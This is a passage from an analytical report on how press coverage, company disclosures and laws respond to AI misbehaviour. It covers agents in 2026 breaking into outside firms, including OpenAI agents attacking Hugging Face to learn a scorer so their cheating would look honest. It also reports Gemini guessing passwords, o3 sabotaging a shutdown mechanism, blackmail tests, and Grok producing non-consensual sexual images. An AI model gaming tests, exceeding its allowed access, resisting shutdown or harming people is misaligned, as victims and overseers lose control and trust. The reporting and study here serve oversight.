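In the Meta case, officials depended on Reuters to learn of the rules. A letter from the Office of Senator Edward Markey shows that Markey had already written to Zuckerberg about AI chatbots in September 2023, nearly two years before the Reuters report. Markey's later letter criticises Meta for not revising the rules until the report made them public, but Meta said it had acted slightly earlier, when Reuters first asked about them.

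Legislators needed the press less in the summer of 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins themselves. The sponsors of the new bills cited the incidents, which congressional staff could have read about in the companies' statements. News coverage may still have made members more confident that their colleagues and voters knew about the attack, but that effect is hard to separate from the effect of the attack itself.

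Lobbying seems to have influenced what the proposals contain. In June 2026, before the disclosures, Anthropic called for mandatory testing of advanced models. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's plan included independent evaluators and fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue. July's bipartisan House proposal also relies on independent auditors, and by September OpenAI was calling for mandatory national requirements. Critics such as David Sacks would see this as companies writing their own rules. The companies may also want rules because they are worried, or because one national law is easier to follow than fifty state laws.

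The political scientist John Kingdon argued that proposals often wait for years until an event gives politicians a reason to take them up. The bills of 2026 fit that description fairly well. An alarming story can affect when legislators act and how many join in, but the people who have already drafted a text have more influence over what the law would do. Companies and campaigners therefore have a reason to have a draft ready before the next incident.

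Lawsuits and testimony can matter as much as news. On 16 September 2025, parents whose children had died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots testified before Senator Hawley's subcommittee. Some of them had sued the companies, and a court can make a company hand over documents that no reporter has been able to obtain. Two days later, Hawley told Zuckerberg in *Hawley Letter to Meta* (Hawley, 2025) that recent testimony had widened the investigation, which the Reuters report had prompted.

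Legislators may also respond differently to a witness in person than to news reports. At the House hearing in June 2025, witness Mark Beall said that people might be growing numb to headlines about the AI race with China. Representative Johnson took him to mean headlines about the dangers of AI and thought Beall might be right, but suspected that what the committee had heard that day had "scared the hell out of" many of its members.

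## What have reporters revealed that companies had not?

Reporters revealed Meta's chatbot rules and its income from scam advertising, which the company had not disclosed. They played a smaller part when AI agents broke into real computer systems in 2026, because victims or developers announced most of those intrusions. The main exception was three break-ins by Google's Gemini models, which Google confirmed only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

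### Who told the public about the 2026 intrusions?

In each case below, a developer's models got into someone else's systems during training, or during tests run by the developer or a firm it paid.

| Developer and target | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who made it public | Time since the event | Time since the developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, without knowing the culprit; OpenAI on 21 July | 3–5 days; 8–10 days for OpenAI's role | 1 day |
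| OpenAI: RubyGems, a service that distributes software | May | Unclear | OpenAI, by mid-September | Up to four months | Unclear |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Probably late July | Anthropic, 30 July | Up to four months | Probably days |
| Meta: outside systems | Before a model's release | Probably late July | Meta, August | Unclear | Probably weeks |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July | The Wall Street Journal, then Google, by 18 September | About four months | Seven to eight weeks |

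Of the last two columns, the one showing the time from discovery to disclosure is the better measure of a company's openness. A company can't disclose a break-in it hasn't noticed, so a long gap between the break-in and its disclosure may only mean that the company's monitoring was poor. The table can't include cases that nobody disclosed.

The "probably" entries depend on Irregular, the Tel Aviv security firm that ran the Gemini test. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Irregular was also involved in incidents that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests* quotes Irregular's spokesperson as saying, "All relevant labs were notified in late July." If Anthropic and Meta learned of their cases from that notice, all three companies received similar news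 at about the same time. Anthropic published within days and Meta within weeks, while Google said nothing publicly until a newspaper contacted it. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of Anthropic's cases to April.

### How the Gemini break-ins came out

In May 2026, Irregular asked Gemini to get information from an invented company. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* explains that the invented company happened to share its name with a real one, and someone had left the test system connected to the internet by mistake. Gemini guessed a password and got into the real company's network. In two other runs, it used login details that other companies had left exposed online.

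Irregular told Google about the break-ins in late July, shortly after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Google says it informed the three businesses and federal authorities. It did not tell the public because it thought break-ins without damage did not warrant an announcement. By September, people at Google, Irregular, three other companies and at least one government agency could have known, so a reporter had several possible sources.

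Of the intrusions, this is the clearest example of the press revealing something a company had decided not to publish. The Journal's report and Google's confirmation established that the break-ins happened, when they happened and who ran the test. Many other writers, including Kerns (2026) in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, then retold the story, but they added no sources beyond the Journal and Google.

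The retellings disagree on important points. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* says the model found a loophole in the test system and used it to get online, while Gulf News says the connection was already open. Kerns's subheading blames human error. Hindustan Times' headline describes the victims as AI companies, although Google did not name them and the article gives no reason to think they worked in AI.

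The accounts also differ on why Gemini stopped. According to Gulf News, Google said the model stopped once it realised that it had reached real companies, which would mean it held back after recognising a mistake. Complex writes that the hacking ended once the system determined that it had gained access, in which case it may simply have finished its task. Google told the Journal that it did not regard the incidents as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, and its argument depends on the first account. A log of the model's actions and reasoning would help settle the question, but Google has not even said which version of Gemini was involved, only that it was not the latest.

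### Hugging Face: the victim speaks first

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's network and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had reported the attack to the police. It had recorded more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, so it could describe the activity in some detail, but it did not know whose model was responsible. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had defeated or an unrestricted one that anyone could download.

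The press could do little to identify who was behind the breach at Hugging Face. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described it as one of the first attacks run by an AI agent. OpenAI found evidence the same day that its own agents were responsible.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes how OpenAI discovered its role in the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, and staff traced it to agents that were taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. In its admission on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was accurate, but the alert came six days after the main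 attack and three days after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly.

The one-day delay in the table also makes OpenAI look better than it should, because some of its staff had seen warning signs much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, acknowledges that in late May an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another alert followed on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the test could continue. The leaders who dealt with a related problem in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating.

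These facts embarrassed OpenAI, and outsiders could hardly have found them without its help. Hugging Face could see what happened on its own servers, but not what OpenAI's staff had noticed in May. OpenAI also revealed that the agents had broken into its internal systems and could read 956 secrets stored there. That part of the incident didn't harm any outside company, so none could have reported it.

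### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI also let outsiders look at the evidence. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, spent a total of six days on its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms:

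- They took no payment from OpenAI.
- OpenAI gave them more than a thousand complete transcripts.
- They could publish the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. They say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report points this out.
- They did not examine the earlier incidents during training, the later break-in at OpenAI itself, or how OpenAI investigated and planned to fix the problem.

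Their main correction concerned the agents' motive. OpenAI had said on 21 July that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, and news reports commonly described this as an attempt to cheat. The investigators found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could make their cheating look like honest work. Forlini presents this as a correction of media accounts, but OpenAI had first given much the same explanation, and reporters without the transcripts had no good way to challenge it.

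The four accounts gave outsiders different things to check:

| Account | What outsiders learned | What they still could not check |
|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal on Gemini | That the break-ins happened, when, and who ran the test | Who the victims were, which model was involved and why it stopped |
| Hugging Face | What the intruder did on its systems | Whose model it was, until OpenAI said so |
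| OpenAI | Which models were responsible and which warnings it had missed | What its researchers had told the agents to do |
| METR and Redwood Research | How the agents acted and reasoned, according to their transcripts | What happened outside the main period of the attack, and OpenAI's own inquiry |

Hugging Face and OpenAI had different reasons to play down the incident. Hugging Face needed customers to trust its security, and OpenAI needed people to believe it could control its models. When both describe an event the same way, we can be more confident that it happened. The two accounts are not fully independent, though, because OpenAI contributed to the technical report that Hugging Face published in late July. Fortune (2026) describes that report as 23 pages long, while OpenAI's update at the time was a few bullet points.

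The accounts also changed as the companies learned more. On 28 July, OpenAI said it had found no other activity by its models as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. By mid-September it had revealed the RubyGems case, which happened two months before that attack. The July statement may have been honest, since it covered only what OpenAI had found by then, but readers had no way to check it.

Reporters contributed mostly by comparing the documents and noticing what was missing. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's 37-page report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents and contains no code, while Hugging Face's report includes specific lines of code and evidence from its systems. She asked OpenAI about the prompt and got no reply. As with the blackmail test, readers need the prompt to judge how far the instructions encouraged the behaviour.

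### Screenshots from ordinary users

Users also see AI misbehaviour that neither companies nor reporters have described. *Scheming in the wild* tried to collect such cases from X. Its three authors work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the UK AI Security Institute funded the study. They looked at posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and narrowed them down in four steps:

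1. They searched for posts that mentioned AI together with words for deception or shock, and that included an image or a link to a shared chat. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence out of nine. It gave 895 posts at least five.
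4. The researchers merged posts about the same event and removed experiments, which left 698 incidents.

The incidents include an agent that deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop, and a coding assistant that falsely claimed to have saved files. The monthly number of incidents rose from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7. The researchers say that misbehaviour may have become more common, people may have used more agents, or users may have begun to post better evidence.

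The total depends heavily on the pass mark. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored five, the lowest passing score, which was given when the evidence was partial, the behaviour was fairly minor or there was some doubt about credibility. The total would have been 182 with a pass mark of six, and 30 with a pass mark of seven.

The researchers compared Claude's scores with those of two human reviewers on 52 posts. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the humans agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude agreed with their combined scores at 0.77. This is encouraging, but the team had picked Claude from nine models because it did best on these same posts, so its score is probably a little high. A test on 52 posts also can't detect rare errors. If Claude wrongly passed one in every 400 of the 183,420 posts, it would produce about 460 false reports, more than half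 of the 895.

Screenshots can also mislead, because someone can edit one or crop out the instruction that caused the behaviour. Links to shared chats are harder to fake, but they don't cover most of the work agents do outside a chat window. A user may also read an ordinary mistake as a lie. A chatbot's confession is weak evidence too, because chatbots often agree with whatever a user accuses them of. The team told Claude to mark down doubtful posts and looked at some cases more closely, but it did not contact every user.

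Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, left out context when it wrote that Gemini manipulated users "like a jealous partner". A screenshot of Gemini's written reasoning showed it planning to look objective while disparaging a rival AI, but according to the study, the user seemed to have asked for a mocking tone. The article did report that most of the cases in the study were low-stakes.

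The OECD's incident monitor found the study through news coverage and recorded its nearly 700 cases as a single incident. The entry's title, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), presents the increase as a change in chatbots' behaviour, although the researchers acknowledged that reporting habits might explain some of it.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much narrower, listing 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception. Some of METR's cases come from tests, so the two totals do not measure the same thing. But its list is short enough for a reporter to check each case.

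### Has anyone seen blackmail outside a test?

David Sacks said in 2026 that, since Anthropic published its results, no one had seen behaviour like the blackmail outside the laboratory. The study of posts on X counts a much wider range of behaviour, including false claims about finished work and unauthorised changes to files, so it does not refute him if he meant blackmail itself.

The closest case in the study, and the only one to score eight, involved an agent that offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer, rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. The evidence is stronger than a screenshot because Shambaugh gave his own account and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained no request for anything like this. The agent pressured someone who stood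 in its way, as Claude did in the blackmail test. But it published its attack straight away instead of threatening to reveal a secret unless he gave in, so this was not blackmail.

If Sacks meant that models behave badly only when researchers steer them towards it, his claim is much weaker. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, but nobody had designed the test to see whether they would break into an outside company.

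The study found no blackmail, but that is also only limited evidence that it never happens. People post screenshots of a chatbot lying about a software bug because they find it annoying or funny. Someone whose AI assistant had threatened to reveal an affair would have good reason not to post the conversation.

### What stops reporters from finding out more?

A reporter who hears about an intrusion from an employee often has to hide the source. Employees and testing firms usually sign confidentiality agreements, so a source could be fired or sued. The reporter may leave out a date or technical detail that only a few people knew, even though it would help readers judge the story. Irregular, a testing firm, has worked with four of the largest AI developers, which gives it a strong commercial reason to keep its clients' problems quiet.

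Contracts also limit what investigators invited by companies can publish. METR and Redwood Research disclosed that OpenAI had the right to remove information from their report, so readers can take that into account.

Even a reporter who obtained technical logs might not be able to use them. Wijk and colleagues needed generous access to OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts quickly. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its attack records with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it switched to a model it could run on its own computers. A newsroom with leaked logs would probably face the same obstacle and have fewer engineers to get round it.

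Without documents or logs, a reporter depends on the company to confirm the story. Reuters had a copy of Meta's chatbot rules, so a denial would have been risky. In the Gemini case, Google's confirmation made the story much more credible, but it also gave the company a chance to supply the most favourable details, such as the claim that the model stopped by itself. If Google had denied everything, most readers would have had to decide whether to believe the newspaper or the company without seeing any evidence.

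Reporters can only request information from companies, but attorneys general can demand it. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review inquiries into the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that these researchers would be able to run the models involved and study their training data. No company is likely to give a newspaper such access, but reporters could still ask who chose the investigators and what the company told them to leave out.

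## Do companies change after bad publicity?

Companies often fix a fault after bad publicity, even when no law requires it. They usually fix what the reports described and leave similar faults elsewhere. The best measurements come from an audit of face-analysis software in 2017 and 2018 and from a study of American workplaces. The evidence on chatbots is weaker because outsiders rarely run the same test before and after a change.

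### The Gender Shades audit

In May 2017, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which calls its version Face++. The test photographs showed members of parliament and included far more women and darker-skinned people than the collections developers normally used. All three products made many more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

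The researchers sent the companies the paper, with company names removed, on 19 December 2017. The New York Times reported the results, with the names, on 9 February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The "gap" in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between a product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups tested.

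| Company | Named in first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced theirs, which is better evidence of its influence than the timing alone. Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several companies at once also helped, since none wanted to be the one that had not improved.

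The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks, because nobody tested their products in 2017. If Amazon's gap had fallen from 50 points that year to 31 by August 2018, it would have improved slightly more than IBM did. The figures therefore show that the named companies improved and were ahead by August 2018, but not that they improved faster than Amazon and Kairos. The publicity also reached Kairos, whose chief executive had published a response to the first audit.

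The effect of the headlines is also hard to separate from that of the private warning. IBM released its new version after 66 days, apparently counting from the December notice. That would be about two weeks after the newspaper article, so IBM's engineers had probably started work before the public knew about the problem.

A better score on this test did not mean that face analysis had become fair. The first paper contained enough detail for a company to rebuild the test and tune its software to it. IBM ran its own version and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the follow-up audit found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. A later US government study tested 189 programs on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African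 American faces as for white faces, depending on the program.

In June 2020, during protests against racism in the United States, IBM left the face-recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police without a federal law. The audit had given campaigners evidence to cite, but the protests seem to have influenced the timing more.

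### Press releases about workplace safety

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used a better comparison group. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, began issuing press releases about employers that had broken safety rules. It issued them when the penalty reached a cut-off, typically $40,000, and sent them to local newspapers.

A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first gets a press release. Johnson could therefore treat the publicity as close to random for penalties near the cut-off. He then compared how other employers behaved after penalties just above and just below it. If they improved more after those just above, the press release was the likely reason.

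According to Talking Biz News, after OSHA issued a press release about a penalty, compliance at other facilities improved by 73%. Their workers also had fewer injuries. Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement in compliance. Inspections are still necessary, because OSHA has to inspect a workplace and impose a penalty before it has anything to announce.

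The evidence suggests employers improved because they feared costly reactions from their workers. For this to happen, workers must hear the news and have some power to respond. The American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect, though Johnson thinks social media might partly replace them.

Most stories about AI misbehaviour probably have a smaller effect. Employers who read about a neighbour's penalty learned that inspectors were active nearby and that the fines were real, whereas an AI company that reads about a rival's blackmailing chatbot learns only that reporters are interested. AI companies depend on skilled staff who can easily find other jobs, so a story that upsets staff may have more influence than one that upsets customers, though no one seems to have tested this.

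### Microsoft and "Sydney"

Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. Within days, users were posting conversations in which it insulted them, or described its feelings and called itself Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it. In the best-known account, published on 16 February, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

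Microsoft first responded to the earlier reports in a blog post the day before Roose's column. It said that the chatbot could become repetitive or adopt an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions, and that it was considering ways to give users more control. On 17 February, the day after the column, Microsoft limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day. It raised the session limit to six on 21 February and to 30 by June.

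Microsoft could introduce the first limit quickly because it only had to stop conversations before they reached the length at which the trouble usually began, without finding out why the model behaved as it did. Reporters who tried the chatbot the following week found that it also ended conversations when they asked about its feelings. This was good evidence that the new restrictions were in force, but harmless questions also triggered them.

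No one seems to have published a proper before-and-after test, such as one that ran the same hundred long conversations in February and June. Similar stories became rarer as Microsoft relaxed the limits, so it had probably made other improvements. But reporters may also have lost interest once the chatbot's odd behaviour was no longer new.

Microsoft had received at least one public warning much earlier. In November 2022, a user complained on its support forum about a rude chatbot called Sydney, which Microsoft was then testing, but the company launched the new Bing anyway. One forum complaint is much weaker evidence than dozens of transcripts, and the model may have changed in between. Still, Microsoft imposed the limit within ten days of the launch, once the transcripts were being widely read.

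### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, many X users began asking the Grok account to undress women and children in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the account posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

The reports and the company's answers followed in quick succession:

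- **By 2 January 2026.** A widely shared apology for an image of two young girls had come from Grok, after a user asked the chatbot to write one. xAI itself had said nothing for days, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026).
- **3 January.** Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. This put the responsibility on users and left the product unchanged.
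- **5 January.** AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published its first large analysis of the images.
- **9 January.** Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to make or edit images. The separate Grok app remained free to use, as Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported.
- **14 January.** The company announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that this applied to paying users too.

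The changes had a clear effect on X. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half of the images in its first sample, from 25 December to 1 January, showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January, the share was below 10%. Most of this fall came before the company announced its block, so the subscription rule or some unannounced filter must have caused it. Verified accounts also went from making 22% of the images before the subscription rule to making nearly all of them afterwards.

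The safeguards were much weaker away from the public account. Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked it to make them look sexually provocative or humiliated, telling it that the people pictured had not consented. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 at the end of the month. With so few requests, the fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. xAI repeatedly answered the reporters' questions with "Legacy Media Lies".

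The reporters tried the same or nearly the same requests on ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three refused every time. xAI later told a Dutch court that it could not prevent all abuse of its tools. That is probably true of any image generator, but xAI's competitors were evidently able to refuse a plain request about a person who had not consented.

In April, NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* reported far fewer such images on X than in January, but found dozens from the previous month. Some users had got round the filter by asking Grok to make a woman copy the pose of a stick figure with its legs apart, and others by asking it to swap the clothes of two women. The company asked to see NBC's findings on a Monday, and by Tuesday most of the images had disappeared from X. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months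 After xAI Pledge* described a similar case, in which WIRED found explicit images of celebrities in Grok's public galleries and xAI removed the ones WIRED had found. Removing the images that reporters find does little for women whose images they miss.

Governments and regulators also put pressure on the company. Two days before it announced its own block on 14 January, Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, had opened its investigation. It is impossible to say how much the press, governments and regulators each contributed. The company's first restriction, on 9 January, came before the national blocks and Ofcom's investigation, but French authorities were already investigating and the European Commission had ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok.

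Ofcom also obtained changes that the coverage alone had not. It had no clear power to investigate images made in the separate Grok service, because British law only partly covers chatbots. But Ofcom said in October that, after talks in January, the company had restricted images of real people in revealing clothing on that service too. The Reuters reporters were still getting such images on 28 January, so the restriction either came later or did not work well. The company has since blocked pornographic images on the service for users in Britain, but people in other countries depend on their own regulators.

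Ofcom had not yet decided whether X had broken the law. In December, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect, Vergnolle (2026) asked in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* whether Europe needed more rules or just had to enforce its existing ones.

### When is it cheaper to hide a problem?

Microsoft and xAI could not hide their chatbots' behaviour, because millions of people could use the chatbots, but a company that finds a problem in its own laboratory can choose whether to tell anyone. A simple model shows how publicity can influence that choice. Let D be the harm to the company from disclosing the problem, such as bad headlines and lost customers. Let R be the harm if someone else reveals it, and q the probability that someone does.

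If the company discloses, it pays D. If it stays silent, it pays R with probability q and nothing otherwise, so silence costs qR on average. A company that cares only about these costs will therefore disclose when

D < qR, or equivalently q > D/R.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company loses 40 if it stays silent about a problem and is exposed, and 10 if it discloses the problem itself. It discloses when it thinks the chance of exposure is above 10/40, or 0.25. If harsh coverage raises the loss from disclosure to 25, the chance has to be above 25/40, or 0.625. A company that expects a 50% chance of exposure would disclose in the first case and stay silent in the second. If the company would lose as much from disclosure as from exposure, staying silent never leaves it worse off.

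When journalists investigate, they make it more likely that a company's hidden problems will come out. When they report that a company knew about a problem and hid it, they make hiding problems more damaging to the company. But they make disclosure more damaging too when they treat a company that publishes an alarming test result as though it had harmed someone. A company that runs no such tests, or keeps the results to itself, avoids that coverage.

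The model leaves out the benefits that disclosure can bring, such as trust from regulators or from staff who care about safety. These benefits reduce D. The model also leaves out the possibility that executives disclose because they think it is right, and the option of publishing only part of the truth, which may harm the company less than full disclosure and make further questions less likely.

### Did developers become less open after May 2025?

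After Anthropic published the blackmail test, social media users criticised the company, particularly over the tests in which Claude reported its users to the authorities, and some said the results made them distrust Claude and Anthropic. Five days after publication, Goldman (2025) worried in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* that other developers might conclude that it was safer to publish less. But Michael Gerstenhaber, who led Anthropic's AI platform product, told her that the company wanted a "race to the top", in which its standards put pressure on rivals to improve theirs.

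Some developers were already publishing safety documentation late or not at all before the blackmail story. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before its model card (a shorter document similar to a system card). In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The reaction to that story can't have caused either decision, so any later omission may just continue an existing practice.

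The record after May 2025 is mixed. In June, Anthropic published the larger blackmail study, in which its own model had the highest blackmail rate. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests on each other's models. In September, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported covert misbehaviour in models from several companies, including OpenAI's own. xAI, however, released Grok 4 in July without a system card and published a model card only in August.

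A broader measure suggests that companies have become less open. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score developers out of 100, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. But the criteria and the companies scored had changed, and the index also covers matters such as training data and computing power, so it is weak evidence about whether companies were hiding misbehaviour.

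Anthropic and OpenAI, at least, kept publishing alarming results after the headlines. We can't tell whether they would have published more without the bad press, and no one seems to have counted the findings in each developer's system cards before and after May 2025. Even a count would be hard to interpret, because a longer list could mean that the company was more open, that it tested more thoroughly or that its model was worse.

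The 2026 intrusions fit the model fairly well. OpenAI was likely to be exposed because its victim had already gone public, and it admitted its part. Google had less reason to expect exposure and stayed silent until a newspaper called. Meta may also have thought its chatbot rules would never become public. But it is easy to choose values of D, q and R that fit after the event. A real test would need the estimates companies made before they decided, which they are unlikely to share.

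Outside testing makes it more likely that misbehaviour will be exposed in any AI product already on sale. In May 2025, OpenAI launched a website with results from its own safety tests. Within days, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. Outside groups like Palisade cannot test models that companies never release.

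### What disclosure laws change

A law can increase the expected loss from staying silent by fining companies that hide problems. If a company must pay a fine F when someone reveals the problem, its expected loss from silence is q(R + F). In the illustration, with D at 25, R at 40 and q at 0.25, the fine would have to be more than 60 before disclosure led to the smaller loss. A law that applies to every developer may also reduce D, because reporters and customers would no longer single out the one company that published its results.

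California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell a state agency about "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies that earn billions. The act's whistleblower protections may matter more, since they make problems more likely to become public.

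The California law would probably not have required Anthropic to report the blackmail test as an incident. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but not behaviour in a test designed to bring it out. This exclusion makes sense if the aim is to track real emergencies, and it avoids punishing companies for testing thoroughly. But it lets companies decide whether to publish many of the findings from such tests. Incident reports also stay confidential, and the agency will publish only anonymised summaries, so journalists will learn that an incident occurred but probably not whose model was involved.

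The EU's AI Act similarly requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators, but not to the public. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services and publish the results. According to AI Forensics, X acknowledged in an assessment published before the scandal that generative AI could spread illegal content, but did not name Grok. The Digital Services Act also did not cover Grok's website and app, where the most explicit images were available.

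## What harm can sensational reporting do?

Sensational reporting makes a finding sound more alarming than the evidence warrants. This gives companies a reason to withhold test results. It may also draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, or make people stop believing warnings. AI models may learn to misbehave from it, because their training text includes the news. Researchers have run experiments on whether attention shifts and on how training text affects models, but there is much less evidence about whether people stop believing warnings.

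### Do stories about rogue AI crowd out present harms?

The essay *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". An expert interviewed for the study *Expert views about missing AI narratives* explained why future dangers might distract people from present ones. The expert said that stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to tell, but that this does not mean the greatest risk lies there. The blackmail test is also an easy story to tell, while a credit-scoring model that marks down people from certain postcodes rarely makes the news.

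Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. The basic procedure was the same each time:

1. The researchers took real headlines and opening passages and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups would read different content in the same style.
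2. They divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five items, which presented AI as a threat to human existence, described immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or described AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing.
3. Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

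The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. "Unclear" means the result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and a dash means the article gives no result.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
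| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (unclear) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (unclear) |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, the last three rows should show falls. Only the impact rating in Study 2 fell, and that fall did not appear in the larger Study 3. The two impact results average out to a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so a small distraction effect remains possible but a large one looks unlikely. Even after reading about extinction, participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

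The experiments don't fully rule out the critics' view. Participants read five headlines once, whereas newspaper readers may see such stories for months. The rating scales also let people give every danger a high score, so nobody had to choose between them. The team also asked participants to rank the dangers, which comes closer to a choice, but it based its main conclusion on the ratings. Finally, the experiments compared headlines about different subjects rather than accurate headlines with exaggerated ones.

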